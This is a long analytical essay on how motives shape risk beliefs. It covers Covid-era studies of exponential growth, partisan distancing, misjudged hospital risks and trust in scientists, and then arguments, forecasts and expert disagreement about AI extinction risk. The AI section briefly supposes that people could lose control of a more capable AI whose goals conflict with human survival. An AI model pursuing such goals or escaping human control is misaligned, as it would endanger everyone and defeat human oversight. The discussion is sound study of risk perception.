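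In the second study, half of the participants first read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses then curved upwards more than the other participants' guesses, and they supported social distancing more. The information about how fast the virus was spreading could have caused this by itself, without the correction about steady growth.

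The third study dealt with this problem. Participants read the current number of cases, learned that it was doubling every three days, and predicted the number 15 days later. Half gave only the final number. The others first wrote down a number for each three-day step, so they had to double repeatedly. Their final predictions were 173% higher, or nearly three times as large, and they were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts and presumably the same hopes, so the extra support came from working out the growth step by step.

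The effect on support was not overwhelming. In each of the two experiments, chance alone would have produced a difference at least as large about twice in 100 tries. Participants also gave their opinions immediately, and it is easier to support a policy than to stay at home for a month. Still, a few minutes of arithmetic changed some people's minds about a policy that would severely disrupt their lives, and those who did it did not reject the alarming answer. Gigerenzer had hoped that understanding risk would make people less afraid, but here people who understood the growth better wanted more precautions.

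People can also support distancing without understanding exponential growth. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* reports a survey of students in Germany, 39% of whom strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. But in two of the survey's three scenarios, more than 80% called breaking the distancing rules "not acceptable", so many of those who misjudged the growth must also have disapproved.

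### Fifteen million phones

In the United States, politicians' messages soon differed by party. Trump and some other Republicans said at times that the virus was less serious than people claimed, while Democrats more often stressed the danger. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, a 2020 study by Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues, used location data from about 15 million smartphones in 3,025 counties to see whether people's behaviour divided in the same way. It compared how much people moved around and visited non-essential businesses from 9 March to 29 May with how much they had done so before.

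Both measures fell nearly everywhere, by an average of 24% in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 and 38% in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. A county's vote predicted distancing better than its number of Covid cases, population density, income or residents' ages. The gap widened as the danger became plain, although Gollwitzer and colleagues had expected it to narrow, and it remained where states had ordered people to stay at home. Infections and deaths later grew faster in the pro-Trump counties that had distanced less.

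Gollwitzer and colleagues cautioned that they had not shown that party loyalty caused the difference. Johns Hopkins University's review of the study gives several reasons for caution. People in a rural county may have to drive further to buy food, whichever party they support. Phone data can't show who wore a mask or kept two metres apart. People who distrust authority might also be more likely both to vote for Trump and to ignore health advice, in which case their vote would be a sign of that distrust.

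Surveys of individuals answer the first of these doubts. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* found that Democrats were more worried than Republicans in the early weeks of the pandemic, and more likely to have changed their habits. Their behaviour also differed later, though by less than the public argument might suggest. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics*, published in 2026, found that Republicans reported 6.6 contacts with other people a day during the first 13 months, and Democrats 5.3. Among people who had any contacts, about 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats wore masks. Independents wore them slightly less often than Republicans did, which loyalty to Trump alone doesn't easily explain.

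In *A tale of two pandemics*, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023) used phone data and 13,334 survey responses collected between April 2020 and February 2021. They found that the parties did not converge, even among people at higher risk of dying if they caught the virus.

That finding is hard to reconcile with one part of Kahan's theory. His oil worker would come to no harm by being wrong about the climate, but a 75-year-old with a bad heart could die from being wrong about Covid. If people adopt their group's beliefs because mistakes don't hurt them personally, the party gap should have been smaller among those at high risk from the virus.

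The gap makes more sense if people honestly relied on different sources. A frightened 75-year-old who wants the truth will turn to the broadcaster and politicians he has trusted for years, as his healthy son does. Gollwitzer and colleagues found less distancing in counties where more people watched Fox News, a conservative channel, even after accounting for how each county had voted. People choose what to watch, so this doesn't prove that the channel changed their behaviour. Loyalty might also be stronger than Kahan's reasoning requires, since people sometimes risk their lives to stay in good standing with a group.

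In an analysis involving the economist Christos Makridis, Gallup found that local infection rates had hardly any influence on how dangerous people thought Covid was. Party, age and race mattered more. People's behavior, however, depended on local rules about masks, bars and restaurants, which they may follow even if they think the rules are silly.

### People who overestimated the danger

Many Americans made the opposite mistake and overestimated younger people's share of Covid deaths. In July 2020 the investment company Franklin Templeton and the polling company Gallup asked people how the deaths were spread across age groups. Fox Business reported in *Americans 'dramatically misunderstand' risk of dying from COVID-19, researchers say* that respondents guessed people aged 44 and under accounted for 30% of deaths, when the true figure was 2.7%.

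In December the two companies asked 5,000 adults what percentage of infected people needed hospital treatment. The right answer at the time was between 1% and 5%. Only 18% of adults gave it (26% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats). According to the Washington Examiner's *Public vastly overestimates risk of hospitalization from COVID-19*, 35% said more than half of infected people needed it. WRAL, a North Carolina television station, reported that 41% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought at least half did.

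Gallup returned to the subject in August 2021, months after vaccines became available. It asked 3,158 adults what share of unvaccinated people and what share of fully vaccinated people had been in hospital with Covid. The table shows the median answer in each group alongside the rates Gallup calculated from government data.

| Group | Unvaccinated people | Vaccinated people |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 33% | 1% |
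| Independents | 13% | 2% |
| Republicans | 10% | 3% |
| Unvaccinated Republicans | 5% | 5% |
| Rate from government data | 0.89% | 0.01% |

The typical Democrat therefore overestimated the risk for unvaccinated people by a factor of about 37, and the typical Republican by a factor of about 11. Official counts miss some cases, but Gallup's larger estimates, which allow for this, are still below 2%. WRAL's summary of the earlier survey said that Republicans consistently underestimated the risks, but on this question they also overestimated them, though by less than Democrats did.

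Democrats were closer to the truth about vaccines. Gallup used each person's two answers to calculate how much protection they thought vaccination gave. The median was 88% among Democrats, 50% among Republicans and 0% among unvaccinated Republicans. Careful studies at the time put protection against hospital admission at about 95%.

We should ask what the people who were too frightened wanted to believe, just as we ask about the doubters. Franklin Templeton suggested that the news media attract readers with frightening stories about young victims, and that in an election year stories blaming the Trump administration for the danger appealed more to Democrats. Some Democrats may have wanted the pandemic to look like a disaster for Trump, but in August 2021, under a Democratic president, 41% of Democrats still said that at least half of unvaccinated people had been in hospital.

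A more mundane explanation is that people tend to overestimate small percentages on all sorts of subjects, including how many immigrants live in their country. Some may also have confused two numbers. In July 2021 the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that over 97% of people entering hospital with Covid were unvaccinated. But Gallup had asked what percentage of unvaccinated people ended up in hospital. A Democrat who remembered the CDC figure and misunderstood the question might have given a very high answer in good faith.

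Motivated reasoning could still have played a part if people adopted beliefs that justified decisions they had already made. Someone who has missed her sister's wedding to avoid the virus will feel better about it if she believes the virus is terrible, and someone who has refused a vaccine will feel better if he believes it doesn't work. But the beliefs might equally have come first and led to the decisions. Gallup asked about beliefs and vaccination status at the same time, so the order is unknown.

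These estimates also do not predict what people did in any simple way. The typical Republican thought that one unvaccinated person in ten had been in hospital. Anyone who felt personally at that much risk would presumably have been very careful, but Republicans were on average less careful than Democrats. Perhaps they thought the risk applied to other people, or perhaps they had never thought about the number until a pollster asked.

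### Trust in scientists after 2020

Americans' confidence in scientists was unusually high at the start of the pandemic. In April 2020, 87% of adults said they had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In October 2025 the share was 77%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists*.

Almost all the lasting decline was among Republicans and happened early. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has changed little since. In October 2025 it was 65%, compared with 90% among Democrats. Among White Republicans, it fell from 85% in April 2020 to 64% in October 2025. Black Americans had been less confident than White Americans before the pandemic, and their confidence in October 2025 was about the same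 as five years earlier.

The size of the decline depends on the starting date, because part of what people call a collapse of trust was the reversal of an unusual, temporary rise. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 24% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in medical scientists in 2016. This share rose to 35% in January 2019 and 43% in April 2020, then fell to 29% by the end of 2021, and was also 29% in October 2025. Strong confidence was therefore higher in 2025 than in 2016, though the share with at least a fair amount of confidence had fallen from 84% to 79%.

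Americans lost trust in other groups as well as scientists. Between 2020 and 2023, their confidence fell in all eight groups Pew asked about, including business leaders and journalists. An explanation that concerns only scientists' mistakes doesn't account for the loss of trust in the other groups.

The same rise and fall appeared in other countries. In October 2026, Gale's *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* reported on the Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey of more than 140,000 adults. In countries surveyed before, during and after the pandemic, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77% in 2018 to 80% in 2020, then fell to 72% in 2025. Strong trust fell by 16 points among people who were struggling financially and by 10 points among those living comfortably. John-Arne Røttingen, who runs the Wellcome foundation, thought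 political fights over masks and vaccines had probably contributed, but the survey does not establish the cause. He also suggested that poorer people see science as one of several institutions that aren't delivering for them, a complaint that has little to do with whether scientists were right about the virus.

### Masks and schools

Critics of the health authorities most often mention masks and schools when they explain why they stopped listening.

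On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, urged Americans to stop buying masks, saying that masks didn't protect the general public but that doctors and nurses needed them. On 3 April the CDC advised people to cover their faces in public. Officials had some good reasons for the change. In February they didn't know how often people without symptoms spread the virus, and there was little evidence about masks outside hospitals. (A large trial in Bangladeshi villages later found that promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about a tenth.) But officials had also worried about shortages, and many people concluded that they had called masks useless in order to save them for hospitals.

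A listener who suspects that officials discouraged buying masks because they were scarce has good reason to trust such advice less. If officials will say "don't buy masks" both when masks don't work and when they work but are scarce, the advice has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she can't learn from it whether masks work. She would be going too far if she ignored the same officials when they say that hospitals are filling up, unless she thinks they had a similar reason to mislead her about that.

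The dates also make it hard to blame the reversal for much of the distrust. Pew surveyed people from April 20 to 26, 2020, more than two weeks after the CDC changed its advice on masks, and found the highest confidence in medical scientists it has recorded. People may have resented the reversal later, when masks had become a political symbol and they looked back for reasons for their distrust. In that case, the reversal gave them an argument for distrust that came partly or wholly from other sources.

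The dispute over schools was about the harm from closures as well as the facts about the virus. American schools closed in March 2020, when nobody knew how much children spread the virus. It soon became clear that very few children fell seriously ill. In June the American Academy of Pediatrics, the country's main association of children's doctors, urged schools to aim to bring pupils back in person. In July Trump demanded that schools reopen, and reopening became another test of party loyalty. Many districts, especially in Democratic cities, taught mostly online until the following spring. Sweden kept its schools for younger children open throughout. In 2022 American pupils' maths scores in the national tests fell by the most on record, and researchers found that children had generally fallen further behind where teaching stayed online for longer.

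Defenders of the school closures answer that teachers and grandparents could catch the virus too, and that test scores also fell in places that reopened early. But a mother who watched her son give up on reading may reasonably decide that the experts counted infections carefully and forgot about nearly everything else. She accepts the warning that the virus was dangerous but distrusts the experts' judgement about what to do. A survey question about whether scientists act in the public's best interests does not separate those two opinions.

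In the 20 months when Republican confidence fell, Americans argued about masks, schools, lockdowns, vaccines and a presidential election, and they heard about most of it from people who already agreed with them. Pew's figures can't separate the effects of these disputes.

### Bird flu, mpox and the next warning

Covid may have made people less willing to believe warnings about other dangers, as many commentators assume, but the surveys of trust don't prove it because they measure attitudes to scientists in general. To show that Covid caused disbelief in a later warning, researchers would have to measure how people responded to that warning and show that they would have responded differently without their experience of Covid.

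Vaccination provides the most suggestive evidence. Gale reports that the United States had almost 3,900 measles cases in 2026, its worst outbreak in three decades, and that childhood vaccination had fallen too low in many places to prevent outbreaks. In the Wellcome survey, 36% of people who would immediately accept a recommended vaccine had a lot of trust in science, compared with 18% of those who didn't get vaccines at all. But distrust of vaccines is much older than Covid, and Wellcome cautioned that other things also influence people's decisions. The largest group, 48%, said they would rather think about a recommended vaccine first, which could mean suspicion or ordinary prudence.

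Mpox, a disease that causes painful sores, began spreading in Europe and North America in the spring of 2022, mostly among gay and bisexual men. In a survey of such men in the United States that August, about half said they had cut down on sexual partners because of the outbreak. After two years of Covid advice, they still acted on a new warning within months. But they were an unusual audience. They could see that the risk applied to them and could do something about it, and many heard the advice from organisations that had earned their trust during the AIDS epidemic. Witte's model would predict a good response from people in that position whether or not Covid had made others more cynical.

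Bird flu is a poor test for a different reason. After the H5N1 virus turned up in American dairy cows in March 2024, health officials followed it closely and some virologists were alarmed, but the CDC repeatedly said the risk to the general public was low. A poll showing that few Americans worried about bird flu would not show that they had stopped believing the authorities, because their lack of worry would match the official assessment.

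An experimenter could get closer to an answer by having half of a group read about the mask reversal and the other half read about something else, then giving both halves a warning about a new virus and comparing their responses. This would measure the effect of a reminder but not of Covid itself, because everyone would have lived through it.

Any remaining distrust also depends heavily on who is speaking. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 British adults in which 63% rated their trust in scientists at seven or more out of ten. The share was only 54% for climate scientists, 42% for scientists in government and 34% for scientists in private companies. Trust had less to do with whether people thought scientists were competent than with whether they felt scientists were on the side of people like them. In the United States, a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public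 Policy Center found more confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that only 33% of Americans had confidence in tech company leaders in November, a lower share than for any other group it asked about.

Asking whose interests an adviser serves is not necessarily tribal. A patient, for example, should want to know whether her surgeon is paid per operation. If people lost trust during Covid mainly in governments, companies and the scientists who work for them, they may still listen to their own doctor's warnings about as much as they did in 2019.

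## Explaining opinions on AI risk by motive, 2008 to 2026

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. They fear that someone might use an AI system to design a deadly virus, or that people might lose control of a system that is more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with human survival. People could check warnings about Covid within weeks, but nobody can check this one that quickly, so believers and doubters often argue about each other's psychology. Believers say that doubters can't face the truth, and doubters say that believers are gloomy, loyal to their friends or trying to sell something.

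### Why people might dismiss the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, gave an early account in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), drawing on experiments about other subjects. In one, people sat in a room while smoke came in under a door. 75% of those who were alone reported it, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky suggested that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about a threat to humanity may also be checking whether anybody else is worried.

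The people in that room had no obvious wish to believe the smoke was harmless. They took other people's calm as evidence, which is usually sensible, but it misled them here because the others were acting.

Another of his examples explains weak feelings better than it explains disbelief. Researchers asked people how much extra tax they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who reacts to human deaths this way could accept that AI might kill billions and be hardly more upset than if it might kill thousands.

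Other biases in the chapter should make people believe predictions too readily. In the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A detailed story about how AI destroys the world might be more convincing than it should be for the same reason. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and now thought the figure was "complete gibberish".

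His only claim specific to extinction was that people seem to think about it as they think about myths and films. People who would never dream of hurting a child might say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He called this an anecdotal observation and noted that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of such risks.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a similar list of biases in 2018 for a draft paper on AI and human survival. By then, psychologists had failed to repeat many famous experiments, so he picked biases that he thought had held up. A prospective co-author asked him to remove the passage because academic AI researchers might not know enough cognitive science to follow it. Critch published it years later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*.

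His list is mostly about the people who build AI. They may overestimate how much control they have, and he cites a review of 53 experiments on this tendency. They may grow fond of a system because they see it every day. A review of 208 experiments found that people come to like things they encounter repeatedly. They may also stick with a failing design because of the work they have put into it. He supports this last point with research on software teams, which is the closest any of his evidence comes to AI.

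These reviews are weaker support than their size suggests. Most are from the 1980s and 1990s, and a review of published experiments can miss unpublished failures. The research on reminders of death also looked strong in a review before a large replication failed. Critch's list also includes unrealistic optimism, which has the statistical problems that Harris and Hahn described. Even if all the biases are real, they may not apply to people who work on AI. For example, an engineer who has spent three years fixing an AI system's mistakes has seen it fail more often than anyone else, and may trust it less as a result.

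PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, mixes research with anecdote on its page *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. According to the page, about 80% of people in disasters show "normalcy bias", the assumption that life will go on as usual. It also says that survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001 waited an average of six minutes before starting to leave the towers, and that people in such situations ask around because they want to hear that everything is fine. But someone who has just heard a bang may ask her colleagues about it to find out what it was.

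PauseAI's best evidence is a remark by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who began to warn about its dangers after decades of working on it. Asked why he hadn't worried earlier, he said it is hard for a researcher's ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it," he said. Vigdis told Norgaard something similar about melting ice, but she was describing a habit she still had, and Bengio had already given up the opinion he was explaining. If Kunda is right that people don't notice their own lopsided searches, Bengio was partly guessing at his own motive, though he had little to gain from admitting it.

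People who worry about AI also suggest more personal motives, usually with invented examples. A manager at an AI company wants his bonus and a bigger house, so he avoids thinking about the danger. A young researcher hears two famous colleagues sound confident and skips the alarming slides in her talk. A third person can't picture how a computer program would kill anyone, and a fourth finds the people who warn about AI annoying.

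All of this surely happens, but not all of it is denial. The young researcher may be as worried as before but keep quiet about it. The listener who can't picture the catastrophe may be asking a fair question about how it would happen.

### Why people might believe in it

Sceptics can explain belief in AI risk in much the same way. Tali Sharot, who ran the disputed experiment on good and bad news, has written that people tend to be hopeful about their own lives and gloomy about their country's future. Someone who already thinks society is getting worse may find it easy to believe that AI will destroy it. People have also been suspicious of other unfamiliar technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified food.

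Loyalty and status could matter too. A woman whose job, friends and reputation depend on AI being dangerous would lose a great deal by changing her mind, as Kahan's oil worker would if he started to worry about the climate. But many people who warn about AI are enthusiastic about technology and think safe AI could cure diseases and perhaps save their parents' lives, which gives them a strong reason to want the danger to be small.

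These explanations are suspiciously easy to apply in either direction. Yudkowsky complained that journalists treated the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, almost as a historical example, which would make people too ready to believe in killer AI. But he and PauseAI also suggest that films make people complacent, because the heroes usually win. If the same film can explain why one person believes the warning and another doesn't, we learn little about either person by citing it until someone measures its effect.

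Carissa Véliz, a University of Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, spoke to The Irish Times in September 2026, just after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. She said that predictions are "wishful", because what we desire influences what we expect, and that talk of doom might be partly a marketing strategy for some people. She also worried that frightened people will hand over power to anyone who promises to keep them safe.

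She also suspected motives on the other side, and said technology executives may overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers protect them. She guessed that the lower published estimates of the risk are probably closer to the truth, but she also thought that forecasts vary so much because "we are clueless". If we are, it isn't obvious why we should prefer the low estimates. She might answer that an extraordinary event should have a low prior probability, but that argument has nothing to do with anyone's wishes.

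Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, considered the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing, which makes AI sound powerful and so attracts investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that warnings had caused the growth, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco, have usually played the danger down, and a company that exaggerates its product's danger risks stricter laws.

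This is a reasonable case against the strongest version of the claim, but it doesn't rule out that some executives have found warnings useful. PauseAI says that AI companies were almost completely silent about the risks until May 2023, but Sam Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI. By September 2026, according to The Irish Times, Altman and Elon Musk were backing calls to slow AI development. Calling for a slowdown would be an odd way to promote a product, although a slowdown can benefit a company that is already ahead.

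A sceptic might also point out that one of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show whether the argument is wrong.

### What a motive proves

In the 1940s, the British writer C. S. Lewis named this mistake Bulverism, after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, he complained that people assume an opponent is wrong and then explain how he became so silly. Lewis argued that to find out whether a man is right about his bank balance, you have to do the sum yourself. If the man is wrong, you can then look for psychological reasons for his error. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes another part of the essay, in which Lewis says the Bulverist tries to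 show that his opponent's beliefs have only causes while his own have reasons.

Yudkowsky gave similar advice at the end of his chapter. He told readers to deal with an opponent's factual errors first, and warned that someone who knows many biases can always find one in an argument he dislikes.

But most people can't check the arguments about AI risk themselves, because they can't read the technical papers and the experts who can read them disagree. If I have to take my accountant's word for my accounts, I should care whether he has been stealing from me. A motive can make someone's word weaker evidence, even though it doesn't make their argument worse. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is by comparing how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were true and if it were false.

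Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She asks Max, who runs an AI company, and he says there is nothing to worry about. If Max would say this 95% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 95/95 = 1, and Ana should stay at 10%.

If Max denies the danger only because he is rich, Ana should disregard his denial rather than treat it as evidence that the danger is real. Suppose she had at first trusted him and lowered her estimate of the risk from 10% to 5%, and then found out about his shares. She should go back to 10%. To go higher, she would need to think that Max is more likely to deny the danger if it is real than if it isn't. For example, a company might hire a public relations firm only when its safety tests go badly, but Ana would need evidence of this.

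The same holds for Nadia, who earns her living by warning about AI and would do so whether or not it was dangerous. A sceptic can fairly ignore her opinion, but that only returns him to the probability of danger he assigned before she spoke, which need not be zero. Even if the people who warn about AI were a cult, that would be a reason to disregard their opinions, and the other evidence would be unchanged.

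Few people are as predictable as Max and Nadia, and a warning can be evidence even when it comes from a profession full of motivated people. Suppose half of all experts would warn whether or not a danger is real, while the other half warn 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. If Ana hears one expert's warning and can't tell which half he belongs to, the chance of hearing it is 90% if the danger is real (50% + 40%) and 60% if it isn't (50% + 10%). The warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so her belief in the danger should rise from 10% to about 14%, compared with about 31% if every expert were impartial.

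Motives also make some statements more informative, namely those that go against the speaker's interest. Suppose Max would deny a real danger 80% of the time and an imaginary one 98% of the time. His denial should lower Ana's belief only from 10% to about 8%. But if he admits the danger, her belief should rise to about 53%, because he is ten times as likely to admit a real danger (20%) as an imaginary one (2%). This is why it mattered to many people that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The dispute about marketing matters for the same reason. If warnings help to sell AI, a chief executive who gives one isn't speaking against his interest, and Ana should treat him more like Nadia.

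### Superforecasters and experts

If motives explain opinions about AI, their influence might be visible when well-informed people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, combining the experts' knowledge with the forecasters' skill was meant to produce agreement. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

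The table gives the median forecasts of what might happen by 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the last from Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe of any kind | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

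Few people changed their minds, and each side could offer a motive for the other's stubbornness. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of the movement think AI is one of the world's most important problems, so perhaps the experts held their views out of loyalty to their friends. But people who think AI might kill everyone have a good reason to join a movement that takes the idea seriously, so the belief may have come first. Superforecasters have built a reputation on not getting carried away, and might not want to risk it on something that sounds like science fiction.

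People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, which counts against explanations based on motives that concern only AI. An expert who wanted AI to sound important would have no reason to exaggerate the danger of disease. The pattern could come from general pessimism or from a considered view that governments handle emergencies badly.

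Some participants who later commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations for the failure to agree. They had argued in written comments, often with anonymous strangers, and one remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten much of what he had been thinking. Another wondered whether dividing people into teams had made them tribal.

The estimates may also be less reliable than they look. In a related survey of the public, people gave estimates of the risk of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. An employee of the institute thought that this would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament hadn't tested it. If the gap in estimates partly depends on how people turn a vague feeling into a number, motives explain less of it.

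We can't tell from the record so far which group to trust. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute checked 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. According to Longterm Wiki, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to AI developments that later happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts evidently hadn't exaggerated how soon these developments would come. But counting only developments that happened favours whoever gives higher probabilities, so this is weak evidence that the experts are better judges of extinction risk.

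The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group who could discuss AI in more depth. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups' opinions again moved little. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement can't come from a lack of information or of contact with other views, because the participants had plenty of both.

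That seems right, but it doesn't follow that anyone was refusing to listen. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. A warning that Ana would count as fairly strong, four times as probable if the danger is real, would move the sceptic only to about 0.5%. Honest people could easily argue politely for two months and barely change their views.

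The groups' views were also closer than they appear from those numbers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some of the sceptics thought there was a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. They seem to have been able to face the idea, but expected slower change. Someone looking for a motive could still reply that it is comfortable to believe in a disaster that is centuries away.

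### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) examined the arguments themselves, using AI language models to break down what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. This yielded 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction and similar dangers. The researchers then compared the reasoning on each side to find the basic disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

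| Kind of claim | Share of the claims speakers made | Share of their basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now or was in the past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superhuman AI would be impossible to control, both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether "good" AI systems could repair the damage a bad one did.

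This makes it less likely that the two sides simply have different values, but it doesn't do much to separate motive from honest doubt. People who are trying to be right will disagree most about causes and forecasts, because those are hard to check. Kunda's theory predicts the same pattern, since it holds that people can believe what they want only where the evidence allows it. For example, people can't easily deny that AI systems now write computer code, but they can find reasons to think these systems will be harmless or deadly in 20 years.

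Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and point out that what people say may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, because most have already defended a position in public. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, having to argue for a side seemed to bias people's reading of the evidence more than belonging to a party did.

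## Covid and climate change as analogies for AI, 2017 to 2026

People who can't check a warning about AI often ask which earlier warning it resembles. Those who are worried tend to choose Covid or climate change, and think the public is repeating a mistake. Their critics draw the opposite lesson from both cases. An influential early comparison, though, was with smoke in a waiting room.

### Smoke without an alarm

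Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, returned to a smoke experiment he had cited in 2008. In the 1960s, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students were much less likely to report the smoke if they sat with calm actors than if they sat alone. Latané and Darley also tested groups of three students with no actors, and five of the eight groups reported nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. If each student in a group had decided independently with that same probability, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

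*The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes the psychologists' description of the students who sat with actors and did not report the smoke. These students kept filling in their questionnaires for the full six minutes while rubbing their eyes, waving the fumes away and opening the window.

Yudkowsky thinks people in such groups are afraid of looking foolish, so they try to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are also trying to seem calm. He couldn't remember a fire alarm that had meant a real fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence than smoke. But people leave when an alarm rings because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it.

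He argued that nothing would play this part for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. There would be warning signs, but people could always explain them away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI was advancing and partly that chess was easier for a computer than they had thought. After any later success, they could again decide that the task had been easier than it seemed. Anyone who waited until worrying was no longer embarrassing would wait too long.

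Yudkowsky also didn't expect experts to announce the moment. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but they flew two years later. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, but oversaw the first one three years later. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers, one of them a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. He concluded that the panelists had been saying what audiences approve of rather than making real forecasts.

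Perhaps they had, but honest uncertainty can look the same. One reader of the essay compared it to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. This takes 20 rolls on average, and even just before rolling the 1, the player should still expect to need 20 more. An expert who says "decades" shortly before a breakthrough may likewise have made the best possible forecast.

### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), who founded the research project AI Impacts, doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rings, but the people sitting with actors stay put. In another film, people hear an alarm and wait until someone in a vest tells them to go. Grace thinks that when an alarm rings, people leave mainly because it wakes them, the noise is unbearable, or they would get in trouble with their school or university if they stayed.

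In her view, people usually become concerned in small steps. For example, one person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and wonders if it's smoke, and a third gets up to look. She knew of no single event that made it acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone layer or Covid, yet people took precautions against all three. Once enough people share a worry, it can also become a sign of which side someone is on. Their friends then expect them to be afraid, and those who stay calm feel embarrassed.

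Grace also asks whether the experiment reveals a mistake at all. There was no fire, and a student with companions has more to go on than a student alone. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the smoke means fire. She expects somebody who has considered the smoke to stay seated 90% of the time if nothing is wrong, and 50% of the time if there is a fire. When both companions stay seated, she should calculate

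*odds of fire = (30/70) × (50/90)² ≈ 0.13*

and lower her estimate to about 12%. But this works only if the others have judged the smoke for themselves. If they are sitting still because she is, their calm has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the three of them may ignore a fire that each would have reported alone.

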